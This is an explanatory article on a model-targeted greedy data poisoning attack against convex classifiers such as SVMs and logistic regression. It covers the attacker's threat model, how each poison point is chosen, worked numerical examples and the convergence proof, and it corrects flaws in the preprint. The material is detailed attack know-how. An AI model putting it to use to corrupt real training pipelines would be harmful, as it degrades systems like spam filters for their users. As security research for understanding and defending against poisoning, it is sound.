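# Online greedy data poisoning that provably steers a classifier to a chosen target model

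## What does it mean to poison a training set toward a chosen model?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to a machine-learning system's training set without touching the program or the finished model. The victim trains on everything collected and ends up with a model that misbehaves to the attacker's advantage. Spam filters are the usual example. They retrain periodically on new mail that users have labelled, so a spammer can make a filter less accurate by sending messages full of words typical of honest mail. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that an attacker may need only a user account to get such data into a system. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% with poisoned data equal to only 3% of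 the honest data, even though the victim first screened the data for anomalies.

In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) describe an attacker who chooses the exact parameters that the victim's model should end up with. Most poisoning attacks instead search for data that cause some harm, such as a high error rate. The attacker adds training points one at a time, each where the victim's current model does worst relative to the chosen one. The paper proves that, for a class of simple models, this procedure brings the victim's model ever closer to the target.

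### The victim's training

In a task with two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, each training example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers describing the item (such as word counts or pixel values) and y is its label, +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a list of d weights, the parameter vector θ, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx. Training means choosing θ. The attack also applies to tasks with more classes and to regression, but Suya and colleagues present it for two classes and run their main experiments on linear models.

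A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly θ fits one example. Support vector machines (SVMs) use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), which is zero when the example is on the correct side of the boundary with yθᵀx at least 1, and grows linearly as yθᵀx falls below 1. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)), which has a similar shape but curves smoothly where the hinge loss has a corner, and never reaches zero.

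Write D_c for the clean set, the N honest examples that the victim would have used without an attack, and L(θ; D_c) for the sum of the losses on them. Without an attack, the victim computes

θ_c = argmin_θ (1/N) · L(θ; D_c) + C_R · R(θ),

where "argmin" stands for the value of θ that makes the expression smallest. The name for this procedure is regularized empirical risk minimization. Its first term is the average loss. The second is a penalty on large weights, usually R(θ) = ½‖θ‖², half the sum of the squared weights, and the constant C_R sets how heavily that penalty counts.

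The guarantees depend on the shape of this objective. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A convex function may reach its lowest value at many points, but it has no other local minima, so a downhill search cannot get trapped above that value. Strong convexity also requires the function to curve upward everywhere at least as much as some fixed quadratic bowl. The function then has a single lowest point, and its value rises at least in proportion to the squared distance from that point. The hinge loss is convex, but it consists of straight pieces, so it is not strongly convex. The penalty ½‖θ‖² is strongly convex, and adding it to the average loss makes the objective strongly convex.

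One dataset therefore yields one model, wherever the optimizer starts. Otherwise, it would be unclear what it means to steer a victim to a given θ. Deep neural networks lack this property, since training on the same data can produce many different networks. Suya and colleagues stay with convex models for two reasons. Researchers do not yet fully understand poisoning even for these models, and many industrial applications still rely on them because they take little compute to run and are easy to debug.

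### What the attacker knows and may do

Suya and colleagues adapt a game between a victim and an attacker from Steinhardt and colleagues. The victim collects a clean training set D_c. The attacker sees D_c and knows the full training procedure (the loss, the penalty and C_R). The attacker picks a target model θ_p and produces a set D_p of n poison points. The victim then trains on D_c and D_p together and obtains a model θ_atk. The attack is more successful the closer θ_atk is to θ_p.

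Full knowledge is a generous assumption. Steinhardt and colleagues defend it by arguing that security should not depend on secrecy and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer a system. Suya and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic in many scenarios, and Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, list it as a limitation of most existing attacks, including their own. The assumption suits a worst-case analysis but leaves open how much an attacker with partial knowledge could do.

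The attacker can add examples but cannot change or delete existing ones. Systems routinely take in product reviews, user feedback and insurance claims, whereas altering stored records would require breaking in. The honest examples therefore stay in the training set and keep pulling the model back toward θ_c, so the poison has to outweigh them.

The attacker may give a poison point any features within the input domain and any label. For images, the domain might be all pixel values between 0 and 1, which allows a picture of a "1" with the label "7", or grey noise that resembles no digit. The limits of the domain matter a good deal. Steinhardt and colleagues note that if the victim trains naively on all the data, a single poison point can in some cases give the attacker control of the model.

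Other work studies weaker attackers. In a clean-label attack, the attacker may alter the features, but an honest labeller supplies the label. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker controls only the labels. An unrestricted attacker can add any point that these two could add, so if the unrestricted attacker needs at least 500 points to reach some model, the weaker attackers also need at least 500. However, an attack that works with freely chosen points may be impossible when an honest labeller assigns the labels.

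### Why aiming directly at harm is hard

Let H(θ) stand for the harm that a model θ does, in the attacker's terms. In an indiscriminate attack, H is the error rate over ordinary inputs as a whole. In a subpopulation attack, H is the error rate on one defined group of inputs, or the rate at which the model gives that group a particular output. The attacker's problem is then to

maximize H(θ_atk) over all sets D_p of n allowed points,

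where θ_atk = argmin_θ (1/(N + n)) · L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) + C_R · R(θ).

This is a bilevel problem, an optimization with a second optimization inside it. The attacker controls the outer level, and the victim's training is the inner one. Mei and Zhu (2015) put training-set attacks in this form in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. They observe that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for solving all of them.

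The poison points affect the harm H only through the trained parameters θ_atk, which generally have no explicit formula. If the attacker moves one poison point slightly, only retraining shows exactly how the model changes. Gradient methods instead estimate the effect on H by multiplying how fast H changes with θ by how fast the trained θ changes as the point moves. The second factor requires working with the inverse of a d-by-d matrix of second derivatives. The estimate holds only for small moves, so the attacker still has to retrain after every round of adjustments.

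Gradient methods also have to fix the labels in advance, because labels are discrete. The second derivatives of the hinge loss are zero almost everywhere, which makes the gradient a poor guide to where a poison point should go, so Koh and colleagues had to use a smoothed version of the loss. The outer problem is generally non-convex even when the training inside it is convex, so a gradient search stops when no small change to the poison points helps, possibly far short of the best attack. The gradient attack of Koh and colleagues took 286 minutes to reach 17% test error on the Enron spam data, using a graphics processor.

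### Fixing the model first

Suppose instead that the attacker has already settled on the model that the victim should learn. H then drops out of the problem, and what remains is to find a set D_p for which

θ_p = argmin_θ (1/(N + n)) · L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) + C_R · R(θ).

The result of the inner optimization is now a known vector, so an attacker can check a candidate set against the target without training anything. Koh and colleagues used this in their KKT attack, which searches for poison points that make the target satisfy the optimality conditions of training. It reached the same 17% error on the Enron data in 27 seconds, without a graphics processor. This comparison covers only one dataset and one pair of implementations, and part of the speedup arises because the hinge loss can make the search for poison points a convex problem. Still, differences in implementation alone probably don't explain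 a speedup of more than 600 times.

Objective-driven attacks maximize a harm directly, while model-targeted attacks try to induce a given parameter vector. Miller explains in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, that an objective-driven attack needs a new design for each objective, whereas a model-targeted attack depends only on the target model, which can encode any objective. Suya and colleagues could therefore use one algorithm for quite different targets, including models that classified every member of a cluster of low-income people as high-income and models that misread roughly 5% to 17% of handwritten digits.

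Separating the choice of target from the attack means that someone still has to find a target that is both damaging and reachable. Suya and colleagues leave that problem to others and use a heuristic from Koh and colleagues. Some problems remain hard even when the target is fixed. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, considers finding the smallest dataset that teaches a learner some exact parameters, which is also a bilevel problem and is NP-hard in general. Getting closer to the target also doesn't necessarily mean doing more damage. Koh and colleagues found that poison aimed at an ambitious target, which it could not fully reach, sometimes did more harm than poison that hit a modest target exactly.

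The idea of a target model came from machine teaching, in which a teacher designs a lesson that leads a student to a particular model. Mei and Zhu recast the teacher as an attacker. In one of their experiments, the target was a wine-quality classifier that put most of its weight on alcohol content. They reached it by altering the features of existing examples in small gradient steps, a method that can get stuck in local optima. Steinhardt and colleagues did not use a target model. They substituted training loss for test loss, so that the attacker tries to raise the same quantity the victim tries to lower, and solved the resulting problem with online learning, in which decisions are made one round at a time. This gave them the min-max attack, which works only for indiscriminate aims. Koh and colleagues used targets again, calling them "decoy parameters", but their KKT attack requires the number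 of poison points in advance and has no proof that its result approaches the target as that number grows. Suya and colleagues, whose preprint appeared in 2020, combined a fixed target with online learning to produce a greedy attack with such a proof. Lu and colleagues later refined the KKT attack and studied which targets a given amount of poison can reach.

### Attainable models

Suya and colleagues limit their guarantee to attainable models, because no attack can steer a victim to a model that training never produces. A parameter vector θ is attainable if it is the unique minimizer of (1/|D|) · L(θ; D) + C_R · R(θ) for some dataset D of allowed points, where L, R and C_R are the victim's loss, penalty and regularization weight.

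A model with very large weights fails this test. Consider an SVM that minimizes the average hinge loss plus a penalty of C_R · ½‖θ‖². The all-zero vector has a hinge loss of exactly 1 on every example and a penalty of 0, so its objective value is 1 on any dataset. A vector whose penalty is greater than 1 has a higher objective value even if it fits every example perfectly, so no dataset can produce it. With C_R = 0.01, the setting that Koh and colleagues used for images of the digits 1 and 7, this excludes every parameter vector longer than about 14.1.

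For logistic regression, Lu and colleagues prove a result that gives a tighter limit on the length of θ. The inner product of θ with the gradient of the logistic loss never falls below about −0.28 for any example. At the minimum of the regularized objective, the average loss gradient plus C_R · θ must equal zero. Taking the inner product of that equation with θ gives C_R‖θ‖² ≤ 0.28, so the length of θ is at most about 5.3 when C_R = 0.01. Both limits come from the penalty, and they loosen as C_R shrinks.

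The definition of an attainable model does not mention the clean set, so the dataset D behind such a model may contain only invented points. A real attacker has to add points to N clean ones. In principle, an attacker who knew D could add copies of it until the clean examples barely affected the average, and the victim's model would approach θ_p. Some sequence of poison points therefore leads to any attainable target. The difficulty is finding such points without knowing D, and using few of them.

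The target models that Koh and colleagues generate give a baseline for that number. They train each one on the clean set plus repeated copies of some examples with flipped labels. If the attacker may add any point in the domain, adding those copies reproduces the target exactly, so a model-targeted attack saves points only if it gets close enough to the target with fewer.

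## How does the attack choose each poison point?

In the greedy attack of Suya and colleagues, the attacker uses full knowledge of the clean set and the training procedure to simulate the victim privately. The simulation repeats three steps:

1. Train the current model θ_t on the clean set plus the poison points chosen so far, using the victim's own loss, penalty and C_R. In the first round there are no poison points yet, so θ_t is the clean model θ_c.
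2. Search all allowed features and labels for the point (x, y) with the largest loss gap, ℓ(θ_t; x, y) − ℓ(θ_p; x, y).
3. Add that point to the poison set.

The attack is greedy because the attacker takes the largest gap available in each round and never revises an earlier choice.

Step 1 is ordinary convex training, and step 2 only compares two known functions of x and y, so neither is a bilevel problem. The attacker learns how an added point changes the trained model by retraining in the next round, instead of predicting the effect of each candidate in advance.

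### Why subtract the target's loss?

A simpler rule would be to add whichever point the current model fits worst, as the min-max attack does. That rule makes no reference to θ_p, so it cannot steer training toward a chosen model. To see what the subtraction contributes, multiply the victim's objective by the number of training examples. With t poison points in place it becomes

F_t(θ) = L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) + (N + t) · C_R · R(θ),

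which has the same minimizer as before. The current model minimizes F_t, so the target has a higher value unless the two coincide. Call the difference F_t(θ_p) − F_t(θ_t) the target's deficit. Adding one more point (x, y) reduces the target's deficit against θ_t by

[ℓ(θ_t; x, y) − ℓ(θ_p; x, y)] + C_R · [R(θ_t) − R(θ_p)].

The first bracket is the loss gap. The second bracket is the same for every point the attacker could choose, so the point with the largest loss gap also gives the largest reduction. If both models have a loss of 3 on some point, adding it raises both totals by 3 and does not favour the target. The point still affects training, by favouring a third model that fits it better.

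A small example shows how much the two rules can differ. It uses the hinge loss with no bias term and two features, each between −1 and 1. The current model is (1, 1) and the target is (−0.5, 3). This loss depends on x and y only through the product z = yx, so we only need to search over z in the square [−1, 1]².

The current model's loss is highest at z = (−1, −1), where it equals 3. The target's loss there is 3.5, so adding this point would favor the current model over the target. The current model's loss exceeds the target's by the most at z = (−1, 1/6), where the current model's loss is about 1.83 and the target's is 0. The two models' first weights have opposite signs, and this point gives the first feature its full magnitude. The second feature is just large enough to bring the target's loss to zero.

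The loss gap counts disagreement anywhere in the input domain, including places the attacker doesn't care about. In the interactive article *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, researchers ran the greedy attack against linear SVMs on two-dimensional data to get one small cluster misclassified. Among the target models that misclassified the whole cluster, they picked the one with the lowest loss on the clean set. The poison points then moved the decision boundary so that the cluster was misclassified, with little effect on the remaining data. With a poor target, some poison points reproduced features of the target unrelated to the cluster. The selection rule can't distinguish disagreement that matters to the attacker from disagreement that doesn't, so the attacker has to account for this when choosing the target.

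### Searching for the largest gap

The loss function determines how hard step 2 is. For the hinge loss, fix the label y and consider the gap as a function of x:

max(0, 1 − yθ_tᵀx) − max(0, 1 − yθ_pᵀx).

Each of the two terms is either zero or linear in x. The boundaries yθ_tᵀx = 1 and yθ_pᵀx = 1 therefore divide the input domain into at most four regions, and the gap is linear within each. If the domain has linear limits, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, finding the largest gap in a region is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The attacker solves one program for each region and label, and keeps the point with the largest gap. When looking for a positive gap, the attacker can skip regions where the current model has zero loss, because the gap there is zero or negative. That leaves two linear programs per label.

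Suya and colleagues use general-purpose convex solvers to find the global optimum of the hinge gap on each linear segment. A linear function on a bounded region reaches its maximum at a corner, which is why the hinge attack tends to select extreme points. In the two-feature example, the chosen point lies where an edge of the square meets the line on which the target's loss reaches zero.

The logistic loss has no linear pieces to enumerate. Its gap is the difference of two convex curves, which can have several separate peaks. For example, with one feature x between −1 and 1, a current weight of 3, a target weight of 1 and the label +1, the gap is about 1.74 at x = −1, falls to about −0.29 near x = 0.69, and rises to −0.26 at x = 1. A search that starts at x = 0.8 and only increases the gap will finish at x = 1, where adding the point would favour the current model. The hinge gap for these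 two weights also dips in the middle, but the attacker can check every piece of it.

For logistic regression, Suya and colleagues use Adam, a gradient method that adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately, and restart it from random positions. They argue that the attack keeps a similar convergence guarantee if the gap this search finds is always at least some fixed fraction of the true maximum. But Adam isn't guaranteed to meet that condition, and an attacker who doesn't know the true maximum can't check it. The support for using this search is therefore mostly empirical. Suya and colleagues list this as a limitation in the published paper, and report that gradient search still solved the problem well in their experiments.

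### A worked example with one weight

The whole attack can be worked out by hand when the model has a single weight θ. This example uses the hinge loss with no bias, a feature x between −1 and 1, the penalty R(θ) = θ²/2 and C_R = 0.1. The clean set has ten identical examples with x = 1 and y = +1. As before, only z = yx matters, and it equals +1 for every clean example.

The clean model is θ_c = 1. A smaller weight would increase the loss on the clean examples by more than it reduced the penalty, and a larger weight would only increase the penalty, because the loss is zero from 1 upward. The target is θ_p = −0.5, which misclassifies all ten clean examples.

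In the first round the gap is (1 − z) − (1 + 0.5z) = −1.5z, which reaches its maximum of 1.5 at z = −1. The attacker therefore adds a clean example with its label flipped (x = −1 with the label +1 would work equally well). After retraining, the model is still exactly 1, so the attacker makes the same choice again. This continues for eight poison points.

The model stays at θ = 1 because the hinge loss has a corner there. Moving θ slightly below 1 raises the loss on the ten clean examples at a rate of 10. With n poison points at z = −1, the same move lowers their loss at a rate of n and the penalty at a rate of 0.1 · (10 + n). The move lowers the total objective only when the combined reduction, 1 + 1.1n, exceeds 10, which first happens at n = 9.

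The first eight poison points reduce the target's deficit against the model θ = 1 from 14.625 to 2.325, even though the model does not move. Each point reduces the deficit by 1.5375, of which 1.5 is the gap and the rest comes from the penalty.

From the ninth point on, the trained model lies strictly between −1 and 1, and a simple formula gives its value: θ = S/(0.1 · M), where M is the number of training examples, clean and poisoned, and S is the sum of their z values. The maximum loss gap is then just the distance between θ and −0.5. The attack proceeds as follows:

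| Poison points added | Current model | Maximum loss gap | Next point chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 1 | 1.5 | z = −1 |
| 9 | 0.526 | 1.026 | z = −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | z = −1 |
| 11 | −0.476 | 0.024 | z = −1 |
| 12 | −0.909 | 0.409 | z = +1 |
| 13 | −0.435 | 0.065 | z = −1 |
| 14 | −0.833 | 0.333 | z = +1 |
| 29 | −0.256 | 0.244 | z = −1 |
| 30 | −0.5 | 0 | none needed |

Three points take the model from 1 almost to the target. The twelfth point then overshoots, making the gap 17 times larger. To correct this, the attacker adds a point with z = +1, which can be an exact copy of an honest example. The choices keep alternating after that. The model after eleven points remains the closest to the target until the thirtieth point, which happens to bring the model exactly to the target.

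A better twelfth point would have been z = −0.1 instead of z = −1. It would have made S equal to −1.1 with M = 22, and the model would have been exactly −0.5. The greedy attacker misses this point because the gap is linear in z, so its maximum is at one end of the interval even when only a tiny correction is needed. To find z = −0.1, the attacker would have to predict the model after retraining, which leads back to the bilevel problem.

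The overshoot shrinks as the dataset grows. Near twenty training examples, one more point moves this model by about half a unit, while with ten thousand it would move the model by about a thousandth of a unit. The initial delay grows in proportion to the number of clean examples. If there were N identical clean examples instead of ten, the model would not move until the number of poison points passed about 0.82N.

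Real examples are not all identical, so no single corner holds the model in place, but a similar delay appears in practice. On images of the digits 1 and 7, Suya and colleagues chose a target SVM with roughly 15% test error and added 6,192 poison points. Test accuracy started at 98.9% for the clean model and was 97.8% after a fifth of the poison points, 98.1% after two fifths and 97.3% after three fifths. It then fell to 92.7%, and to 85.9% at the end. The loss gap may have been shrinking all along, since accuracy is a different measure, but an attacker who judged progress by accuracy alone could have given up before most of the damage occurred.

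### When to stop

The attacker can end the loop in three ways. The first is to stop after T poison points, perhaps because the attacker can't get any more into the dataset. The second is to stop when the model is ε-close to the target, meaning that its maximum loss gap (the most its loss exceeds the target's on any allowed point) is at most ε. The third is to stop when the model meets an accuracy requirement, such as a test error of at least 10%.

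In the worked example, a budget of twelve points would leave the model at −0.909, which is worse than with eleven. But the attacker has already trained every intermediate model and can submit only the first eleven points. A threshold of ε = 0.05 would stop the attack at eleven points, while ε = 0.01 would require all thirty. Requiring the model to misclassify the clean examples would also stop the attack at eleven.

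An attacker with a fixed budget of poison points would want to know the most damage those points can do. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) point out in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* that the 2021 guarantees instead concern reaching the target as the budget grows.

Suya and colleagues mainly use ε-closeness because they aim to reproduce a given model. The check requires no extra computation, since step 2 already computes the maximum gap. It is less reliable for logistic regression because an imperfect search can only underestimate the maximum, so the attack may stop while a larger gap remains somewhere in the domain.

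The maximum loss gap also depends on the order in which the models are compared. In the two-feature example, it is about 1.83 from the current model to the target but 3.5 from the target to the current model, so it is not a distance in the usual sense.

In the SVM experiments, Suya and colleagues set the threshold ε to 0.01 on Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, to 0.1 on the digit images, and to 2.0 on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, each represented by 2,048 numbers. "ε-close" therefore describes a much looser match on Dogfish than on Adult. A point on the decision boundary has a hinge loss of 1, so at ε = 2.0 a point may have zero loss under the target model while the current model puts it well on the wrong side.

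The experiments in *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* use the accuracy rule, stopping the attack once the model misclassifies at least half of the targeted group in the test data, even though the target model misclassifies the whole group. In earlier runs, the researchers continued until the model misclassified every member, and found that a few outliers often determined how many points the attack needed. Stopping at half better measures how hard the group as a whole is to attack, but the final model may still be some way from the target model.

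### In what sense is the attack online?

The attack is online because the attacker chooses the poison points one at a time, each based on the current model, which depends on all the earlier points. Suya and colleagues can therefore analyse the repeated retraining as follow-the-leader, the online learning rule they use to prove convergence.

In the setting that Suya and colleagues study, the victim receives the finished dataset, shuffles it and trains once, so the attack does not require a victim that learns online. The attacker doesn't need to control the training order, because the victim's objective is a sum over examples and has the same minimizer in any order. The intermediate models exist only in the attacker's simulation. A separate line of work studies attacks on streaming learners, which update as each example arrives, so the timing of a poison point can affect the result.

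Because the attack chooses points in sequence, a single run also covers every smaller budget. The first 500 points of a 2,000-point run are the same ones a 500-point run would produce, provided the training and search steps give the same results each time. An attacker can therefore keep adding points until they reach their goal, without guessing the number beforehand.

The number of poison points an attack needs is hard to guess. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* includes two attacks on the Adult data that aimed to get low-income people classified as high-income. The clean model classified both targeted groups perfectly, but the attack needed 281 poison points for divorced people in craft and repair jobs and 1,490 for people who had never married.

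## Why does it converge, and what exactly is guaranteed?

The convergence theorem bounds the maximum loss gap that remains after T poison points. Its proof treats the attacker's simulation as an online learning game. In each round i, a learner picks a parameter vector θ_i, the environment reveals a loss function l_i, and the learner incurs the loss l_i(θ_i). The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameter vector in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

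Follow-the-leader, perhaps the simplest rule for such a learner, plays the vector that minimizes the sum of the loss functions revealed so far. *A Generalized Approach to Online Convex Optimization* (2024) traces the rule to Hannan's 1957 work.

A regret bound normally protects a learner from a hostile environment. Suya and colleagues use one to help the attacker, treating the victim's training procedure as the learner and the attacker as the environment. Low regret means that the trained models do, on average, almost as well as the target on the poison points. The attacker picks each poison point where the current model does worst relative to the target, so a model that does almost as well as the target there does almost as well everywhere.

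### Retraining as follow-the-leader

To make the victim's training match the rule, the clean set goes into round 0 and each poison point gets a round of its own:

l_0(θ) = L(θ; D_c) + N · C_R · R(θ),

l_i(θ) = ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i) + C_R · R(θ) for the i-th poison point.

Each example carries its own copy of the penalty, so the sum of rounds 0 to i is

F_i(θ) = l_0(θ) + l_1(θ) + … + l_i(θ),

which is N + i times the victim's objective on the clean set and the first i poison points. The leader is therefore exactly the retrained model.

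From here on, θ_i is the model the attacker holds when choosing the i-th poison point. It minimizes F_{i−1}, so it was trained with i − 1 poison points, and θ_1 is the clean model θ_c. In their appendix, Suya and colleagues let the learner start round 0 with a random model but then assign it the clean model's loss. This slip is harmless because the sum of losses can start from θ_c.

### The target's deficit as a budget

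The proof follows the target's deficit from the previous section. After i poison points and retraining, it is

E_i = F_i(θ_p) − F_i(θ_{i+1}).

It can't be negative, because θ_{i+1} minimizes F_i. At the start it equals l_0(θ_p) − l_0(θ_c).

Adding the i-th poison point lowers the deficit against the old model θ_i by l_i(θ_i) − l_i(θ_p). Retraining then finds a better model than θ_i, which raises the deficit again by

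r_i = F_i(θ_i) − F_i(θ_{i+1}).

Since the deficit can't fall below zero, the total of all reductions can't exceed the starting deficit plus everything that retraining adds back:

Σ [l_i(θ_i) − l_i(θ_p)] ≤ l_0(θ_p) − l_0(θ_c) + Σ r_i,

where both sums run from i = 1 to T.

It remains to show that retraining adds little back. Take R(θ) = ½‖θ‖², and let G be an upper limit on the length of the gradient of any l_i at the models the attack produces. The old model θ_i minimizes F_{i−1}, so F_{i−1} has zero slope there, and the slope of F_i at θ_i comes from l_i alone. Its length is at most G. Meanwhile F_i contains N + i copies of the penalty, so its curvature is at least C_R(N + i) in every direction. A function with slope at most G and at least that much curvature can fall by no more than G²/(2C_R(N + i)) before it turns upward. Hence

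Σ [l_i(θ_i) − l_i(θ_p)] ≤ l_0(θ_p) − l_0(θ_c) + Σ G²/(2C_R(N + i)).

The corner in the hinge loss causes no trouble, since any slope between those on its two sides can serve as the gradient.

The last sum is at most (G²/(2C_R)) · log(1 + T/N), where log is the natural logarithm. Suya and colleagues derive the same kind of bound from McMahan's (2017) general theorem on follow-the-leader. They then replace each 1/(N + i) with the larger 1/i, so their stated bound grows like 1 + log T and no longer tightens when the clean set is large.

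In the one-weight example from the previous section, retraining adds nothing back for the first eight poison points, because the model does not move. At the ninth point the model moves and retraining adds back about 0.21, which is below the general bound of about 0.32 for that round (with G = 1.1).

### From regret to the maximum loss gap

So far the argument holds for any sequence of added points. The greedy choice enters when we write out the left-hand side. Let m_i be the maximum loss gap of θ_i. Because the attacker picks the point where the gap is largest,

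l_i(θ_i) − l_i(θ_p) = m_i + C_R · [R(θ_i) − R(θ_p)].

If the current model has a larger penalty than the target, the second term is positive, so a small total implies a small gap. If the target has the larger penalty, the second term is negative and might cancel a large gap, leaving the total small while the model is still far from the target.

The published version of the theorem excludes this case through a condition on the target. Suya and colleagues require θ_p to be attainable with a penalty weight of C_R(1 + δ) for some δ > 0, slightly more than the victim uses. This means that some dataset D of allowed points has θ_p as the unique minimizer of its average loss plus C_R(1 + δ) · R. Comparing that objective at θ_i and at θ_p shows that the average loss gap on D is at least C_R(1 + δ) · [R(θ_p) − R(θ_i)]. The maximum gap is at least as large as any average gap, so

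m_i ≥ C_R(1 + δ) · [R(θ_p) − R(θ_i)].

The penalty difference can therefore cancel at most a fraction 1/(1 + δ) of the gap, and at least δ/(1 + δ) of it survives:

l_i(θ_i) − l_i(θ_p) ≥ (δ/(1 + δ)) · m_i.

Inserting this into the budget inequality and dividing by T gives a bound on the average maximum loss gap of θ_1 to θ_T. At least one of these models is no worse than the average, so

smallest m_i ≤ ((1 + δ)/(δT)) · [l_0(θ_p) − l_0(θ_c) + (G²/(2C_R)) · log(1 + T/N)].

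For a fixed clean set and target, the right-hand side shrinks to zero on the order of log T / T as T grows.

The starting deficit is a sum over the clean examples, so it grows in proportion to N, while the logarithm depends only on the ratio of poison to clean points. With a large clean set, the guarantee therefore depends mostly on that ratio. Suppose the target's regularized loss exceeds the clean model's by 0.1 per clean example. Even if we ignore the logarithmic term, the theorem doesn't guarantee a gap as small as 0.1 until there are as many poison points as clean ones.

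The same term gives a better bound for targets that fit the clean data well. Suya and colleagues use this to justify Koh and colleagues' heuristic of preferring target models with low loss on the clean set. This reading is reasonable, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so a target with a worse bound may still be easier to reach in practice.

### Where the preprint and the published theorem differ

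In the preprint, Suya and colleagues assume only that the target is attainable with the victim's own C_R, and they replace δ/(1 + δ) in the derivation above with a constant γ. For each attainable model θ whose penalty is smaller than the target's, they divide its maximum loss gap by the penalty difference R(θ_p) − R(θ). They then define γ = 1 − C_R/C, where C is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of these ratios.

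Their lemma shows that each ratio is greater than C_R, and they conclude that C is also greater than C_R and γ is positive. This doesn't follow, because infinitely many ratios can all exceed C_R and still come arbitrarily close to it. In that case C equals C_R, γ is zero, and the bound divides by zero.

This can happen even for an ordinary target. An example is the earlier one-weight SVM, with C_R = 0.1 and z = yx between −1 and 1, when the target is √10 (about 3.162). This target is attainable because a dataset whose examples all have z = √0.1 (about 0.316) produces it. For a model with a slightly smaller weight, √10 − h, the maximum loss gap is h/√10 and the penalty difference is √10 · h − h²/2. Their ratio is always above 0.1 but approaches 0.1 as h shrinks, so γ = 0.

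The published condition repairs the argument by requiring every ratio to be at least C_R(1 + δ). The target √10 fails this condition because no dataset can produce a weight that large under any stronger penalty. An attacker who generates the target by training can satisfy the condition by using a heavier penalty than the victim's. A penalty 10% heavier gives δ = 0.1 and multiplies the bound by 11, while doubling the penalty gives δ = 1 and multiplies the bound by 2. The heavier penalty also limits how extreme the target can be, which may reduce the damage the attack does.

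For SVMs, the preprint's appendix gives an explicit estimate, γ ≥ 1 − 2C_R · R(θ_p), which is also exactly zero for the target √10. Its derivation allows arbitrarily large features, but then the gradient of the hinge loss has no upper limit G, so the estimate can't simply be combined with the regret bound. With bounded features, the estimate can be too high. For the original target of −0.5 it gives 0.975, but the correct value with z between −1 and 1 is 0.95.

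The preprint's main text states the theorem with L(θ_p; D_c) − L(θ_c; D_c) in the numerator, while the proof in the appendix also includes the penalty difference N · C_R · [R(θ_p) − R(θ_c)]. The appendix is right. The missing term grows with the clean set, and leaving it out makes the bound too small if the target has larger weights than the clean model. A target with large weights can even have a lower unregularized loss on the clean set than θ_c, which would make the main text's difference negative, although the regularized difference never is.

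The preprint's abstract also states that the distance to the target falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of poison points, but the first remark after the theorem gives a rate of log T / T. The abstract may reflect an earlier, weaker analysis, because the appendix requires regret of order at most √T before it proves the logarithmic bound. Suya and colleagues dropped the square-root rate from the published abstract, and their conference slides give log T / T.

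### Does every attainable target still work?

According to the published abstract, the attack converges to any attainable target, but the theorem's condition excludes some of these, such as √10. For the usual penalty R(θ) = ½‖θ‖², strong convexity guarantees convergence to the excluded targets too, but at a slower rate.

Suppose θ_p is attainable with the victim's own C_R, so that some dataset D has θ_p as its minimizer. The objective on D has curvature at least C_R, so at any other model θ it exceeds its minimum by at least (C_R/2) · ‖θ − θ_p‖². The maximum loss gap is at least the average gap on D, which gives

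l_i(θ_i) − l_i(θ_p) ≥ (C_R/2) · ‖θ_i − θ_p‖².

The budget inequality now limits the sum of the squared distances to the target, so the best model's distance is at most of order √(log T / T). This argument needs no δ, and it bounds the distance between the parameters for any convex loss with bounded gradients. The maximum loss gap also goes to zero, because bounded gradients keep the losses of nearby models close.

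The slower rate makes the guarantee much weaker in practice. In the one-weight example with target −0.5, this version guarantees a distance of at most about 0.92 after 1,000 rounds, while the version with δ guarantees a loss gap of at most about 0.044. In this example, the loss gap equals the distance as long as the model's weight is between −1 and 1, so the two figures measure nearly the same thing.

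### Why strong convexity matters

Follow-the-leader can perform very badly when the objective is not strongly convex. Suppose a learner picks a number θ between −1 and 1 in each round, and the successive losses are 0.5θ, −θ, θ, −θ and so on. After the first round the leader is −1, which gives a loss of 1 in the second round. The leader then becomes +1, which gives a loss of 1 in the third. This pattern repeats, so the learner's loss is 1 in every round after the first. The fixed choice θ = 0 always has zero loss, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

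With a penalty of ½λθ² added to each loss, the leader after t rounds is only 1/(2λt) from zero, and its loss in the next round is about that large. The sum of 1/t grows logarithmically, so the regret does too.

Something similar happens in the one-weight attack if the victim uses no penalty. With nine flipped points the trained model is still 1, with ten every value from −1 to 1 minimizes the loss, and with eleven the model is −1. No dataset makes −0.5 the unique minimizer, so the attacker can't reliably steer training to it. In the published version, Suya and colleagues call strong convexity critical for this reason. Without it, the weights may change drastically from one round to the next, and the attack may fail to converge.

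*No-Regret Learnability for Piecewise Linear Losses* (2014) shows more generally that when a learner chooses from a region with flat sides, regret must grow at least on the order of √T for a large class of piecewise linear losses. Another learning rule might achieve regret of that order and still give convergence, but the attacker cannot choose the rule because the victim retrains by follow-the-leader. The hinge loss is piecewise linear, which suggests that the faster logarithmic rate for SVMs comes from their regularization penalty.

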